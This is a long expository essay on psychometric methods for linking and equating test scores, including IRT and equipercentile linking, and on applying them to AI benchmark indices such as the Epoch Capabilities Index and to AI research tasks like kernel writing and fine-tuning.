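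*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) avoids the term "calibration" because some testers use it for linking tests of different difficulty and others use it for fitting an IRT model. The usual example of the first use is linking tests for successive school grades, where the results can depend on the method. On several such scales from the 1980s, mostly ones built with IRT, weaker pupils seemed to catch up with stronger ones, while other methods showed a different pattern of growth. An index that tracks AI models from easy tasks to hard ones could also give results that depend on the linking method.

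Holland also describes battery scaling, which links tests of different abilities taken by the same group. The SAT's verbal and mathematical scores, for example, have the same distribution in a reference group of students tested in 1990. A student whose mathematical score is higher than their verbal score did better in mathematics, relative to that group. But using the link to convert a verbal score into a mathematical one would be meaningless.

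### The five requirements for equating

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set five requirements:

- Both tests measure the same construct, which is the testers' word for the ability or knowledge behind the scores.
- Both tests are equally reliable, so chance affects their scores to the same extent.
- The link is symmetric. If it matches a speedup of 8 to an accuracy of 64%, it also matches 64% to 8.
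- The link is equitable. Test-takers of any given ability have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The link is population invariant. It comes out the same whichever group of test-takers the tester uses to estimate it.

Moses adds that both tests must have the same conditions, such as time limits and scoring rules, and that their reliability must be high as well as equal.

Two tests that are not equally reliable also fail the equity requirement, although *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. Consider an agent that averages 50 on a common scale and needs 60 to succeed. It succeeds 2% of the time if its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5, and 31% of the time if the standard deviation is 20, so it is better off taking the noisier test. An agent that averages 70 is better off taking the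 steadier test, where it succeeds 98% of the time instead of 69%. The National Research Council recounts, as testers' lore, that a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable form.

No two real tests meet all five requirements perfectly. The psychometrician Frederic Lord proved that testers can strictly equate scores only if the scores are perfectly reliable. Moses treats the requirements as goals for test design and uses them to describe how far a weaker link between tests falls short.

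### Three ways to collect the data

In a single-group design, everyone takes both tests. Students may get tired, or learn something from the first test that helps with the second. Neither problem affects AI models if every run starts fresh, so this design suits them unusually well.

With random groups, half of the test-takers sit one test and half sit the other. This takes many more of them, because any chance difference in ability between the halves looks like a difference between the tests. If σ is the standard deviation of accuracy, ρ the correlation between the tests and n the number of test-takers in each group, the standard errors of the link at the average score are roughly

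single group: σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

random groups: σ × √(2/n)

Suppose scores on each task have a standard deviation σ of 10 points, and the correlation ρ between the two tasks is 0.8. If ten models attempt both tasks, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 2 points. If five models attempt one task and the other five attempt the other, the standard error rises to 6.3, and getting it back to 2 would take 100 models.

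The third design is for groups that differ in ability. Each group takes its own test, but the tests share some questions, and results on these common items show how much the groups differ. Testers call the common items an "anchor test", but they are a set of questions, whereas the anchors of an anchored score are fixed results. Moses gives a long-standing rule that there should be at least 20 common items, or 20% of the test, and recommends that they represent the whole test. Two kernel suites could share kernels as common items. A kernel suite and a fine-tuning suite have no natural common items, because a shared kernel would represent only the kernel suite.

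### Linking speedup to accuracy

Suppose five models each write a kernel and fine-tune a model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 58% | 64% | 68% |

Equipercentile linking matches scores that have the same standing in the group. If F(x) is the share of the group with a speedup below x, counting half of those exactly at x, and G is the same function for accuracy, the accuracy that matches x is

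e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x))

The 8× model scores higher than three of the five models. Counting the model itself as half gives 3.5 out of 5, so its percentile rank, F, is 70%. An accuracy of 64% has the same percentile rank, so 8× matches 64%.

Linear linking matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average:

l(x) = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X) × (x − μ_X)

μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, X is speedup and Y is accuracy. The base-2 logarithms of the speedups are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The accuracies have a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of 10.04 percentage points. A speedup of 8 has a logarithm of 3, so it corresponds to an accuracy of 56 + (10.04 / 1.414) × (3 − 2), or about 63%.

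| Speedup | Equipercentile | Linear, on log₂ speedup | Linear, on speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 42% | 46% |
| 2× | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| 4× | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 8× | 64% | 63% | 59% |
| 16× | 68% | 70% | 74% |
| 1,024× | Nothing above 68% | 113% | 1,929% |

The choice between speedup and its logarithm, which changed the anchored scores of models A and B, also affects linear linking. It does not affect equipercentile linking, because taking logarithms does not change the models' order.

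Neither method works for a model that scores far outside the group's range. Linear linking matches a speedup of 1,024× to an impossible accuracy of 113%. Even the 399× speedup that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview would match an accuracy of 103%. Equipercentile linking stays within the possible range only by giving every speedup above 16× the same accuracy as 16×.

Both methods also ignore whether the same models do well on both tasks. If the five accuracies were shuffled among the models, both links would stay exactly the same. The correlation shows whether the link is any use for individual models. According to Moses, Dorans proposed making a concordance only if knowing one score removes at least half of the uncertainty about the other:

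1 − √(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0.5, so ρ ≥ 0.866

That figure assumes prediction by regression. Moses calculated that a linear link, which predicts slightly less well, requires a correlation of 0.875. Across the five models, the correlation between log speedup and accuracy is 0.986, well above 0.875.

### When a different group gives a different link

Suppose another developer trains five models with an emphasis on writing kernels. Their accuracies are the same as before, but their speedups are 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In this family, 8× is the second-worst result and matches an accuracy of 50%, but in the first family it matched 64%. Linear linking on log speedup gives 49% for this family and 63% for the first. The kernels and the tests are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of models.

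Dorans and Holland measure this failure by comparing each group's link with the link for everyone together. At a given score x,

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_g × (e_g(x) − e(x))² ) / σ_Y

where e_g is the link for group g, w_g is the group's share of the test-takers and e is the link for everyone. A value of 0 means that the groups agree perfectly. With all ten models together, linear linking matches 8× to 56%, and each family's own link is 7.1 points away from that, so the RMSD is 7.1/10.04, or 0.71 standard deviations. The same measure averaged over all ten models' speedups is 0.74.

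Testers traditionally worry about a difference if it is at least half the unit in which they report scores. For accuracies reported in whole percentages, that is half a point, and the two families are 14 points apart. Moses also repeats a warning that the RMSD can hide a large gap between two particular groups. A small family of specialists would barely change the average, so comparing the groups' links directly is worthwhile.

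The correlation is 0.986 within each family but 0.81 across all ten models. Dorans's rule would therefore allow a concordance for either family alone but reject one for both together. An evaluator who had tested only the first family would see a very high correlation and have no warning that the link would fail for the second.

The link between the SAT and the ACT fails in the same way, though less badly. Mathematics makes up half of the SAT's verbal and mathematical total but only a quarter of the ACT's summed score. The link differs between male and female students and between ethnic groups, which Moses attributes largely to this difference in mathematical content.

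### State tests and school districts

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests for American schools. Opponents suggested linking the existing tests instead. Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could cover commercial tests, state tests, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students.

The Council's committee concentrated on fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics tests. It decided that neither a single scale nor reporting individual students' scores on the NAEP scale was feasible. Linking only a few of the tests would be no easier unless they were very similar. A difference in content, format, margin of error, purpose or consequences for the people tested could make a link misleading.

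Earlier attempts to link tests had shown these problems. A study of 2,824 students in North Carolina predicted the state's average NAEP results with only modest error, but the predictions needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In a study of four states, the 95% confidence interval for one student's linked score was almost 2 standard deviations wide. The most successful project, in the early 1970s, linked eight reading tests at a cost of $1 million. It was obsolete by the time it came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

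Links can also fail when the tests stay the same. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, as teaching shifted toward what the state tests covered. A link made before that change would overestimate later NAEP results. Similarly, a link between two AI suites would overestimate results on one suite if developers started training their models on tasks like those in the other.

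Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018), in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, had more success with a less ambitious aim. They wanted to compare the average scores of school districts in different states, for research only. Every state has a NAEP average and standard deviation, so they placed each district on the NAEP scale according to its position within its state:

district's NAEP average = state's NAEP average + (d / √r) × state's NAEP standard deviation

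Here d is the district's distance from the state average on the state test, in standard deviations, and r is the state test's reliability. Noise in the test makes districts look closer to the average than they are, and dividing by √r corrects for this. If a state has a NAEP average of 240 with a standard deviation of 35, and its own test has a reliability of 0.9, a district half a standard deviation above the state average on that test would have an estimated NAEP average of 258.

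The researchers checked the link against real NAEP results from up to 20 large urban districts, which they had not used to make it. The estimated and real averages had a correlation of 0.95. The estimates were 1.8 points too high on average, or about 0.05 standard deviations, and the typical error was 4.1 points. Errors were similar in size for boys, girls and three ethnic groups. Some of the largest overestimates were for Atlanta in 2009, and these came from systematic cheating on the state test rather than from the link.

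Reardon and colleagues consider the link accurate enough to study national patterns, but not to make fine distinctions between districts in different states. Two commentaries on their paper, *Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking*, assessed the link. Bolt (2021) found preliminary support for it as a research tool, and Davison (2021) saw inconclusive signs that its error might depend on a district's level. Moses and Dorans showed that links between districts' average scores can vary from state to state even when the correlation is 0.98 or higher.

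An average over thousands of students removes most of the noise that makes individual scores hard to link. Evaluators usually want to score individual models, but they can reduce the noise by running each model many times, which isn't possible with a student. Repeated runs don't remove a bias specific to the model, such as an unusual strength in kernels. Evaluators can look for such biases by leaving some models out when making the link and then checking its predictions against those models' real results, much as Reardon and colleagues did.

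### Kernels, losses and fine-tuning against the five requirements

Equating requires tests to measure the same construct, and kernel writing, language-model training and fine-tuning do not. Writing a fast kernel takes knowledge of the chip, while fine-tuning depends heavily on finding good data and teaching a model to answer in the right format. These differences are part of the reason to run all three tasks.

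Two tasks can correlate highly without measuring the same ability. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer AI models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two tasks will correlate across several generations of models. A stricter test is to compare models released at about the same time, whose ranking can change from task to task, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

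Putting every task on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't supply a common construct either. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, all use the same numerical scale, but nobody equates their scores across research topics. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that acceptance rates for papers with similar scores differed by topic. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the acceptance rate averaged 53% in the five topics where it was highest and 7% in the five where it was lowest. These are extremes, and in 2026 the median gap between two topics was 6 percentage points. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality that the scores miss.

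Reliability is unequal, but an evaluator can do something about it. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance / number of runs)

Suppose the models' true accuracies and the noise in a single run each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Reliability is then 0.5 with one run, 0.8 with four and 0.94 with sixteen. Running a kernel task sixteen times may be affordable. Sixteen runs of Rank and colleagues' fine-tuning suite could cost $28,000 for one expensive model, using the top of their range for model fees and GPU rental. Repeated runs also wouldn't remove the differences between the tasks' time and hardware budgets.

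Symmetry is the only requirement that the evaluator can meet just by choosing the right formula. Equipercentile and linear links are symmetric, but regression isn't.

Equity fails if a developer cares which task an evaluator uses. The developer of the kernel specialists would want to be judged on kernels when advertising a model, and on fine-tuning when trying to show that the model is not dangerous. Unequal noise also undermines equity, because a weak model is more likely to get a lucky high score on the noisier task.

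Population invariance is the hardest requirement to check because there are so few models. A national testing programme can estimate a link from thousands of students and compare subgroups. Zhou and colleagues ranked 11 agents, and splitting them by developer, or into open-weight and closed models, leaves about five in each group. With the same assumptions as before (σ of 10 points and ρ of 0.8), a single-group link from five models has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between two such links has a standard error of 4 points. A comparison this small could easily miss a real difference of less than about 8 points.

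Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the models as independent. Several may be successive versions from one company, or may have learned from similar data, so ten models can provide much less information than ten unrelated test-takers. The models also aren't a random sample of any population, especially not of future models. Moses warns that some of the most serious failures come from estimating a link in one group and applying it to another, which an index of AI progress does every time a new model comes out.

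### Links that are still defensible

Evaluators can come close to equating scores within one kind of task. They could randomly divide the 235 kernel problems from Lin and colleagues into two sets, run every model on both under the same conditions, and adjust the scores for any difference in difficulty. The US Army's testers similarly assigned questions at random to alternate forms of an intelligence test in the First World War to prevent cheating. A second set of kernel problems would be useful if the first leaked into training data.

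Two different kernel suites could support a concordance, and so might two measures of language-model training, such as the loss after a fixed time and the time taken to reach a fixed loss. The evaluator would have to show that the two sets of scores have a correlation of at least 0.866 and that the link between them is similar for different developers' models. If the correlation is lower, the evaluator can still predict one score from the other. For example, they could use a task that is cheap to run to forecast results on an expensive one, provided they report the margin of error and don't treat the forecast as a score on the expensive task.

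Battery scaling is the strongest remaining way to link scores from kernel, loss and fine-tuning tasks. Each score then measures how well a model did relative to a reference group, and the evaluator can average the scores without claiming that the tasks measure the same thing. Keeping the reference group fixed also prevents new models from changing the order of existing ones, which can happen with ranks and min-max scaling.

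The choice of reference group still affects the scores. With the first family of five models as the reference group, linear linking on log speedup converts model A's kernel speedup of 20 to 72.5 and model B's speedup of 5 to 58.3. Averaging these with their fine-tuning accuracies of 56% and 72% gives 64.2 for A and 65.1 for B. Using the kernel specialists as the reference group lowers both kernel scores by 14 points but leaves B ahead by the same margin, because the speedups in the two families have the same spread.

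Changing the spread can reverse the order. If the evaluator leaves the strongest of the five models out of the first group, each doubling of speed becomes worth 8.05 points instead of 7.1. A then scores 65.9 and B 65.8.

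## Estimating one underlying ability from many task scores

Battery scaling works only if every model in the reference group has attempted every task. Evaluators rarely have such complete data, because they stop testing old models and can't afford to run each new one on everything. Item response theory (IRT) can put all the models on one scale without complete data, as long as enough of them have taken more than one test. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. It explains each score by two quantities that nobody can observe directly, the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty.

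### A curve for each benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses their equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The curve is S-shaped, so scores level off when a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for a model.

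The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

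Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as the spread of difficulty within a benchmark. If the questions range from very easy to very hard, the score climbs slowly over a wide range of capability. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few points on the capability scale.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. As Fithian points out, the ECI is not tied to an outside quantity in this way. It can therefore include benchmarks that have no human completion times, but its values are harder to interpret.

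### How overlapping models connect separate tests

Rearranging the equation gives the log-odds of a correct answer, where p is the score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

Suppose three tests all have a slope of 1, and two models have each taken two of them:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 88% | 50% | Not taken |
| Model Q | Not taken | 73% | 27% |

P's log-odds are 2 on test 1 and 0 on test 2, and Q's are 1 on test 2 and −1 on test 3. If we set test 1's difficulty at 0, P's capability is 2. P scored 50% on test 2, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Q's capability is 1 above test 2's difficulty and 1 below test 3's, so Q's capability is 3 and test 3's difficulty is 4. We can now predict that P would score 12% on test 3 and Q would score 95% on test 1, although no model took both of those tests.

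In practice, the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so a computer has to search for the values that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model would do little to connect the benchmarks to one another.

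Some benchmarks have few or no tested models in common. Epoch AI lists scores on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder problems, up to research level). No model on the list took both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five took both GSM8K and OTIS, scoring 82–92% on the first and 1–7% on the second. Those scores show that OTIS is harder but not by how much, because all of them are near the flat ends of the curves relating ability to score. The index has to estimate most of that gap from other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

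A suite of kernel tasks could be added to such an index if some of the models that attempted it also had scores on benchmarks already in the index. If a developer tested only its own unreleased models, and only on kernels, the results would have no link to the rest of the index.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. The predictions also stay the same if we divide every capability and difficulty by some number k and multiply every slope by k:

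kα_b(C_m/k − D_b/k) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is, so somebody has to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is 46% ahead on the older scale and 15% ahead on the newer one, but neither percentage is meaningful, because capability is at best on an interval scale, which has no true zero.

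Because two models define the unit, a model's position on the scale can change even when its own scores on the tasks stay the same. Suppose that adding new benchmarks reduces the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 from 1 unit to 0.8 on the scale used in the calculation. The gap must still equal 20 points, so every other gap grows by a quarter. A model 2 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move from 170 to 180.

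### The Bayesian version of the ECI

Ho and colleagues estimated a single best value for each quantity. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a version of the index that estimates a range of plausible values instead. The index now combines 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI selected. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included, but its more extreme scores then count too.

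The new version also has an explicit model of noise. Observed scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2 × noise_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where noise_b is the benchmark's own noise level at an expected score of 50%. If that level is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. The distribution of the noise, called a beta distribution, can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.

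The published ECI is the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. The calculation produces thousands of complete sets of plausible values. If the equation is right, the share of sets in which one model has a higher value than another estimates the probability that it is more capable.

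To check their scale against something outside it, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used the rest to validate it. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and single benchmarks had a median of 0.62. The resulting conversion is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, this gives about 4 minutes, the same as Fithian's estimate. For GPT-5 it gives 3 hours, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agreement is good evidence that the index tracks skill at software tasks over several years. It is weaker evidence that the index tracks differences in that skill between models released in the same month, because newer models do better on almost everything.

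### Fitting a speedup to a bounded curve

The ECI equation can only produce values between 0 and 1, so it can fit accuracy directly but not speedup. An evaluator has to convert speedup to that range first, and many conversions keep the models in the same order. For example, suppose the baseline is 100 ms, the hardware limit is 4 ms, and the kernels from Model A, Model B and a third model take 5 ms, 20 ms and 80 ms. Their speedups, s, are 20, 5 and 1.25, so each kernel is four times as fast as the next.

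| Conversion | 80 ms | 20 ms | 5 ms | Log-odds gained from 80 to 20 ms | Log-odds gained from 20 to 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the baseline's runtime saved, 1 − 1/s | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 1.56 |
| s / (s + 5) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Share of the greatest possible speedup, s/25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 2.77 |

Since capability is proportional to the log-odds, the conversion determines which of the two improvements counts as the larger gain. Estimating the slope from the data doesn't change which is larger, because the slope multiplies both gaps by the same factor. Only the conversion in the middle row gives equal gains for equal multiples of speed.

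Capping the score at the expert's result would be worse, because models A and B would both score 1, which becomes 0.999 under Epoch AI's rule, and the scores would no longer show A's fourfold lead.

Loss needs a conversion too. One possibility is e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. It turns A's 3.8 nats into 0.022 and B's 3.3 nats into 0.037. Both are below 0.1, so neither would count towards the four scores a model needs to enter the ECI. An anchored score would spread the results over more of the curve, but the anchors would affect the estimated ability.

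The evaluator can also drop the bounded curve and assume that a score, such as the logarithm of the speedup, rises in a straight line with ability. This may reduce accuracy only a little. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) predicted how models would rank on unseen benchmarks, and a straight-line method did slightly better than their curves, with a rank correlation of 0.849 compared with 0.839 in the stricter of two tests. However, all their scores came from benchmarks with natural limits, and they include only scores that they can put on a normalised scale.

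### What determines a benchmark's weight

With anchored scores, a task's weight depends on the distance between its anchors. With IRT, it depends on the slope. In the standard version of the model, two models that took the same tests come out in the order of their weighted totals:

total = α₁ × score₁ + α₂ × score₂ + … + αₙ × scoreₙ

Epoch AI's treatment of noise changes the formula, but steeper benchmarks still count for more. With the middle conversion for the kernel, the anchored scores for loss, and unconverted accuracy, model A leads by 0.30 on the kernel, and model B leads by a combined 0.785 on loss and accuracy. If loss and accuracy have the same slope, A ranks above B only when the kernel's slope is more than 2.6 times as steep. A difference of that size is realistic, since ARC-AGI's slope is about 2.6 times WeirdML's.

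Each task's slope comes from the results of all the models tested, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between tasks. But the slope measures how sharply scores on the task rise with the common ability, which may not match how much the task matters to AI research. A task that requires an unusual skill will tend to get a shallow slope, because its scores are only loosely related to scores on the other tasks. If that skill is the bottleneck in automating research, the index will give little weight to the most important task.

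The estimate also depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are included. Suppose a model's kernel results point to an ability of 2 and its fine-tuning results point to 0. With equal weight on each, the estimate is 1. If the evaluator lists the kernel benchmark twice, the estimate becomes (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or 1.33. Splitting the benchmark into two halves has the same effect when the high score comes from a particular skill at kernels, because both halves fully reflect that skill. In either case, the kernels' weight doubles relative to fine-tuning, and the margin of error shrinks even though nobody has run a new test. IRT assumes that, once we know a model's ability, its score on one test carries no further information about its score on another, and two halves of one benchmark badly violate that assumption.

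Lin and Lin tried to correct for this. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about 10% of the possible combinations. They fitted one rising curve to each benchmark and used an AI model to measure how similar the benchmarks' written descriptions were. The weight of benchmark i is

1 / Σ_j e^(−d_ij² / 2h²)

where d_ij is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks i and j, and h sets how close two descriptions have to be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, which contributes 1. A benchmark unlike any other therefore has a weight of 1, and two with identical descriptions have a weight of a half each. In the example, this brings the estimate back to 1.

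When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with these weights and 1.95 places with equal weights. The weights didn't make the index better at predicting results on unseen benchmarks, but adding more benchmarks did. The average rank correlation rose from 0.804 with ten selected benchmarks to 0.839 with the full collection.

Their method has two weaknesses for research tasks. It reduces the weight of kernel suites with similar descriptions, even if they provide independent evidence. It can also give the wrong weights when developers report different benchmarks. If a model has a score on only one of two similar suites, kernels get half the intended weight, and equal weighting can be more stable. Lin and Lin fixed this second problem by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks reported for it.

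### One ability or several

All of these estimates assume that a single number can summarise a model. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. It does less harm when the benchmarks agree more closely.

Model rankings agree quite well across benchmarks. Epoch AI compared rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI gives this agreement as the reason for building a single index.

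These correlations probably overstate the evidence for a single underlying ability. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Release dates also raise the correlations, as Epoch AI notes. Two benchmarks that each had a correlation of 0.85 with release date, and nothing else in common, would still have a correlation of about 0.72 with each other. The ECI's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but the index includes their scores, and the lowest correlation is 0.46.

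The differences between models' actual scores and those predicted from a single capability number also follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that on the bug-fixing suite SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers of Claude and Gemini optimise for different things. Epoch AI found a second component in benchmark scores, after general capability, and named it "Claudiness".

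A single scale does not work once people are included. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate science, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. In the statistical model, the expected score on every test rises with capability, so it cannot predict that people will score above an AI model on one test and below it on the other.

One extension of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker, covering abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Its test-takers also include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single-ability model does. By August 2026, the best AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, but human experts were still ahead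 on abstract puzzles.

The finding that a single ability cannot explain the scores is more certain than the finding that there are four. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten put the human groups in different places on the scale for agentic tasks. The fourth ability may be partly an artefact of missing data, because nobody has run recent models on the tests that define it most clearly.

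### Evidence from research tasks

There is little evidence on whether one ability explains results on AI research tasks. Epoch AI's four categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". WeirdML is close to research work, but a high correlation between mathematics and coding scores doesn't establish that scores on kernel writing and fine-tuning are also correlated.

Research suites test too few models to show on their own whether their tasks measure one underlying ability. Zhou and colleagues ranked 11 agents on six tasks. If two of those tasks had a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.92, so the tasks could measure anything from nearly unrelated skills to practically the same one.

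Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks has more data, but the tasks are mostly software engineering, with some machine learning. The model gives each system one ability and each task one difficulty. It also includes a term for each pairing of system and task, because some systems consistently do better or worse on a particular task than their ability and its difficulty predict.

METR's November 2026 update focuses on AI research and development. Besides time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues use a modelled index called the MCI, whose method they explain in an appendix. The update covers both checkable tasks and tasks that require judgement, and models do worse on the second kind. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On designing evaluations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below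 the bar" a year earlier.

Judgement tasks could be harder than checkable tasks on the same scale, so a gap in scores between them doesn't prove that they need different abilities. If they did, the models' ranking would change, with some models ahead on checkable tasks and behind on judgement tasks. Testing for this requires scores on both kinds of task for many models from about the same date. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

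### Whether equal steps are equal gains

If the equation is right, steps on the ECI are equal in the limited sense that a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, whether the model starts at 120 or 150. That factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML.

Claims about the speed of progress need more than that, whether they concern Epoch AI's acceleration of 2024 or the 1.9-fold one that EconoTimes reported on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Suppose the best model's index is 130, 140 and 160 at the start of three successive years. Progress seems to have doubled from 10 points a year to 20. Now replace every capability and difficulty C with

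log₂((C − 120)/10)

The best model's values become 0, 1 and 2, and the acceleration is gone. If we redraw the benchmarks' curves to match, the new scale predicts the same scores as the old one. The only reason to prefer the old scale is that every benchmark has a logistic curve on it. Unless we require logistic curves, the scores determine only the order of the models.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* criticises the ECI mainly because its logistic curve is a convention, and other curves can fit the data about as well. A model that scores 27% is placed 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 88% is placed 2 units above it, only because the curve has that shape. Lewis accepts that the choice among ordinary curves makes little difference to the broad picture. Even replacing the ECI with the models' ranks gives a correlation of about 0.97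 with the original. But ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress, since a company could double the measured speed by releasing twice as many models.

The best defence of equal steps applies to a stricter model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which every test has the same slope. With slopes of 1, the difference in log-odds between models A and B on any test is

(C_A − D_b) − (C_B − D_b) = C_A − C_B

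The difficulty cancels, so the gap between two models is the same on every test. Elo ratings in chess have the same property, since a given rating lead changes the odds of winning by the same factor at every level of play.

A theory called conjoint measurement, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, supports the Rasch model without assuming a logistic curve. It works from the order of results alone. Suppose model 1 does at least as well on test 2 as model 2 does on test 1, and model 2 does at least as well on test 3 as model 3 does on test 2. If results depend only on ability minus difficulty, then

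C₁ − D₂ ≥ C₂ − D₁ and C₂ − D₃ ≥ C₃ − D₂

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives C₁ − D₃ ≥ C₃ − D₁, so model 1 must do at least as well on test 3 as model 3 does on test 1. Stretching the scores can't create or remove this pattern, but real results could contradict it. If the results pass this check and several others like it, ability and difficulty are both on interval scales.

The ECI does not meet an even simpler condition from the same theory. If results depend only on ability minus difficulty, the easier of two benchmarks must be easier for every model. On the ECI's curves, a model at 140 scores 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so which benchmark is easier depends on the model. Curves with unequal slopes always cross like this. An evaluator could avoid the crossings by selecting only benchmarks with nearly equal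 slopes, but would have to discard a lot of data.

The psychologist Joel Michell objects to the whole approach. He argues that psychometricians build into their models the assumption that mental abilities are quantities, with differences that can be equal or unequal. Whether they are is an empirical question, and a good fit doesn't settle it, because a differently stretched scale could fit equally well.

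The assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve is partly an assumption about how the question writers spread difficulty. Suppose each question has a sharp ability threshold, so that every model above it succeeds and every model below it fails. A model's score is then the share of questions with thresholds below its ability. That score follows a logistic curve only if the question writers happened to spread the thresholds in a logistic pattern, and this would have to be true of all 41 benchmarks.

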